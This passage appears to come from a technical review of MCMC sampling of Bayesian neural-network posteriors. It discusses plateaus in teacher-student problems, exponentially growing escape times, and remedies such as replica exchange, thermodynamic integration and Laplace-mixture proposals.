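where $W^{*}$ are the teacher's weights and both networks list their units in matching order. With weights of variance 1, the overlap is near 0 for an unspecialized unit and near 1 for one that has learned the teacher's feature almost perfectly.

With little data, the unspecialized state dominates the posterior. Above a certain amount of data, the specialized state dominates, but a chain may not reach it. Barbier and colleagues ran HMC from random weights on networks with one hidden layer. The test error fell quickly to the value predicted for the unspecialized state. In the larger networks it plateaued there and approached the specialized state's lower value very slowly. The time to escape the unspecialized state grew exponentially with $d$ for both ReLU and tanh, whether the output weights were all equal or took four values.

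With Gaussian output weights, the tests for exponential slowing were inconclusive. A unit with a large output weight affects the labels more, so its features can be learned from the data sooner. If the output weights vary continuously, units can specialize a few at a time, starting with the most influential. If all the output weights are equal, the units have to specialize together, which makes the transition abrupt.

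Simpler weights do not necessarily make sampling easier. When each hidden weight could only be 1 or −1, Metropolis–Hastings reached the specialized state only if it started near the teacher. Piccioli and colleagues note that sampling a network's posterior is NP-hard in general, so researchers believe that no efficient method works in every case. This worst-case result does not imply that sampling is hard for a particular set of photographs.

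Identities that hold in equilibrium also held on this plateau. In a planted problem at equilibrium, the teacher's output and a sampled network's output are two independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution has variance $v$, their expected squared difference is $2v$, while the error of the posterior average is $v$. An average over $s$ independent samples therefore has an error of

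$$v\Big(1+\frac1s\Big).$$

Barbier and colleagues found that HMC followed this rule in both the unspecialized and specialized states. A researcher checking the rule would therefore have found that single samples had twice the error of the average, as expected, even when the chain was in the wrong state.

Barbier and colleagues also trained networks with the optimizer Adam and saw the same fast improvement, long plateau and slow descent. The time spent on the plateau again grew exponentially. Giving the trained network five times as many hidden units as the teacher lowered its error to that of an average over five samples from the unspecialized state, but the network still did not specialize in a practical time.

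Deeper networks have more intermediate states where a chain can stop. In networks with two hidden layers, the theory allows states in which only the first layer, or only some of the first layer's units, has specialized. The second layer cannot specialize unless the first one has. Experiments with chains started from the teacher confirmed this order for Gaussian output weights, but they do not show how a chain started from random weights would move through the intermediate states.

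This work does not explain the drop in the photograph experiments. Those networks had hundreds of weights per example and no teacher, and networks in the planted problem do not specialize at such moderate loads. The general pattern may transfer: the sampler quickly approaches a state that looks stable and agrees with a theory of that state, but the time to escape it can grow exponentially with size.

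### Starting from both sides

The most direct remedy is to start chains in both states. In planted problems, the teacher's weights can serve as the second start. With real labels, one could take weights from a chain that has already dropped from the plateau, or cool a chain until it reaches a lower loss and then return it to the original temperature. If chains started on the plateau and in the lower state reach the same averages, the result does not depend on which of the two starts was used.

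When chains disagree, at least one is stuck, but it could be any of them, including one that starts from the planted teacher. The teacher's weights are an exact posterior sample, but the chain may explore only the region close to them, and its later samples are then closer to the teacher than independent samples would be. Barbier and colleagues found that such chains stayed in the specialized state even at amounts of data where the unspecialized state dominated. The chains' test error, measured against the teacher, was too low, which is another reason to monitor observables that do not involve the teacher.

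Starting chains from trained networks does not guarantee that they reach the other state either. In the planted problem, Adam stopped in the same state as HMC, so chains started from Adam's solutions would probably have agreed with chains started from random weights.

### Tempering and replica exchange

Higher temperatures can help chains cross barriers. Wenzel and colleagues point out that this is a common use of several temperatures in Monte Carlo simulation, where the purpose is to sample the original target accurately rather than to replace it. In replica exchange, one runs copies of the network at different temperatures and regularly proposes to swap the weights of two neighbouring copies. If only the loss is divided by the temperature, the swap between $T_i$ and $T_j$ has the acceptance probability

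$$\min\Big(1,\;\exp\Big[\Big(\frac1{T_i}-\frac1{T_j}\Big)(E_i-E_j)\Big]\Big).$$

The swaps preserve the correct distribution at every temperature. A copy can warm up, cross a barrier and cool down on the other side.

Neighbouring temperatures have to be close for swaps to succeed. If 500 examples constrain 500 outputs, the typical loss is about $500\,T/2$, or 2.5 at $T = 0.01$. Between temperatures of 0.01 and 0.0125, a swap at the typical losses succeeds with a probability of about four in a million. A gap of 5 percent raises the probability above one half, but covering the range from 0.01 to 0.1 then takes nearly 50 copies. Ten times as much data would require about 150 copies, each slower to run.

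Replica exchange may still fail at an abrupt transition when the hot copies are all in one state and a second state becomes dominant only at lower temperatures. Some copy has to find the second state near the temperature where the two have equal mass, and the barrier there may still grow with the network's width. If the obstacle is a shortage of volume, as in the single-peaked examples of Bandeira and colleagues, heating does little to remove it. The copies can then swap frequently and all miss the second state.

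### Free-energy estimates

When chains remain in different states, the missing number is the ratio of the states' posterior masses. *Thermodynamic integration* can estimate it by changing the strength of the data gradually. If $\beta$ multiplies the loss and rises from 0 at the prior to 1 at the posterior, the normalising constant $Z_\beta$ satisfies

$$\frac{d\ln Z_\beta}{d\beta}=-\frac{\langle E\rangle_\beta}{T}.$$

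To compare the masses of the plateau and the lower state, one would start a chain in each at $\beta = 1$ and reduce $\beta$ until the chains merge. The area between their curves of average loss against $\beta$, divided by $T$, is the logarithm of the mass ratio. If $T = 0.01$, the chains merge at $\beta = 0.6$, and the lower state's average loss is 0.2 lower between there and $\beta = 1$, the logarithm is $0.4\times0.2/0.01 = 8$, so the lower state has about 3,000 times the mass of the plateau.

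This works only if the chains follow a continuous path and equilibrate at each value of $\beta$. If one of them jumps to the other state, the integral is missing information where it matters. One check is to increase $\beta$ again and see whether the losses retrace the same curve. If they follow a different curve, that is a sign of metastability.

Baglioni and colleagues used a related calculation on the prior to estimate the probability of values of $Q$, the scale of the kernel, that direct sampling would almost never produce in a wide network. They multiplied the prior by a power of $Q$ to make those values typical, increasing the power in small steps and starting each chain from the last weights of the previous step. The number of steps grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, whereas direct sampling needs exponentially many draws. They also ran each sequence in both directions to check that the results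 agreed. The published work does not apply such a calculation to the masses of the plateau and the later state.

A cheaper estimate replaces each state with a Gaussian around a minimum of the loss. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, analyse a mixture of such Gaussians in which minimum $k$ has the weight

$$c_k\propto\frac{e^{-E_{\text{reg}}(\theta_k)/T}}{\sqrt{\det H_k}},$$

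where $H_k$ is the matrix of curvatures at the minimum. The exponential rewards a lower loss and the determinant penalises a narrower region. Suppose that one minimum is lower by 0.1 at $T = 0.01$, which favours it by a factor of 22,000, but its curvature is 1 percent higher in 2,500 directions. The narrower shape costs it a factor of about 250,000, so it has only about an eleventh of the other minimum's weight.

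Egéa and colleagues also use the mixture to propose jumps between modes in a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, so the sampler does not have to cross the barriers in small steps. As the temperature approaches zero, the acceptance rate approaches 1 under their assumptions. These include a finite number of smooth minima with positive curvature in every direction, but ReLU networks have kinks.

The dimension $d$ is another obstacle. The error bound of Egéa and colleagues contains the term $13\,d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by a constant that depends on the shape of the minima. If that constant is 1, a posterior over 160,000 weights would need a temperature below about $10^{-18}$ for this term to fall below 1. The formula could still be accurate at higher temperatures, but the bound does not guarantee it. The plateau may also contain very many small minima, or a region where the noise keeps the chain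 away from any minimum. In either case, a single Gaussian would describe the plateau badly.

### Repeating the runs at several sizes

Small networks can reveal escapes from the plateau that would take too long to observe in large ones. One would keep the depth, temperature and load fixed, run many chains at each width, and record when they leave the plateau. If the average escape takes 20,000 steps at a width of 100 and 240,000 at 150, exponential growth predicts about 3 million at 200 and about 60 billion at 400. A chain that stayed on the plateau for 10 million steps at a width of 400 would then be very weak evidence that it never escapes.

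Two widths are not enough to establish exponential growth, since a power law can fit the same two points. In this example, a power law would predict about 1.4 million steps at a width of 200 and about 100 million at 400. With enough runs, measurements at 200 could already help distinguish a power law from exponential growth. If escape times are exponentially distributed, an average over ten chains is uncertain by about 30 percent.

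The smallest networks may not show the plateau, because the two states are hard to distinguish when the barrier is low. The transition may also begin at a greater depth in small networks than in large ones. Smooth behaviour at small widths is therefore weak evidence that a large network has no plateau. If escape times grow steeply with width, there is good reason to distrust a flat history from a larger network.
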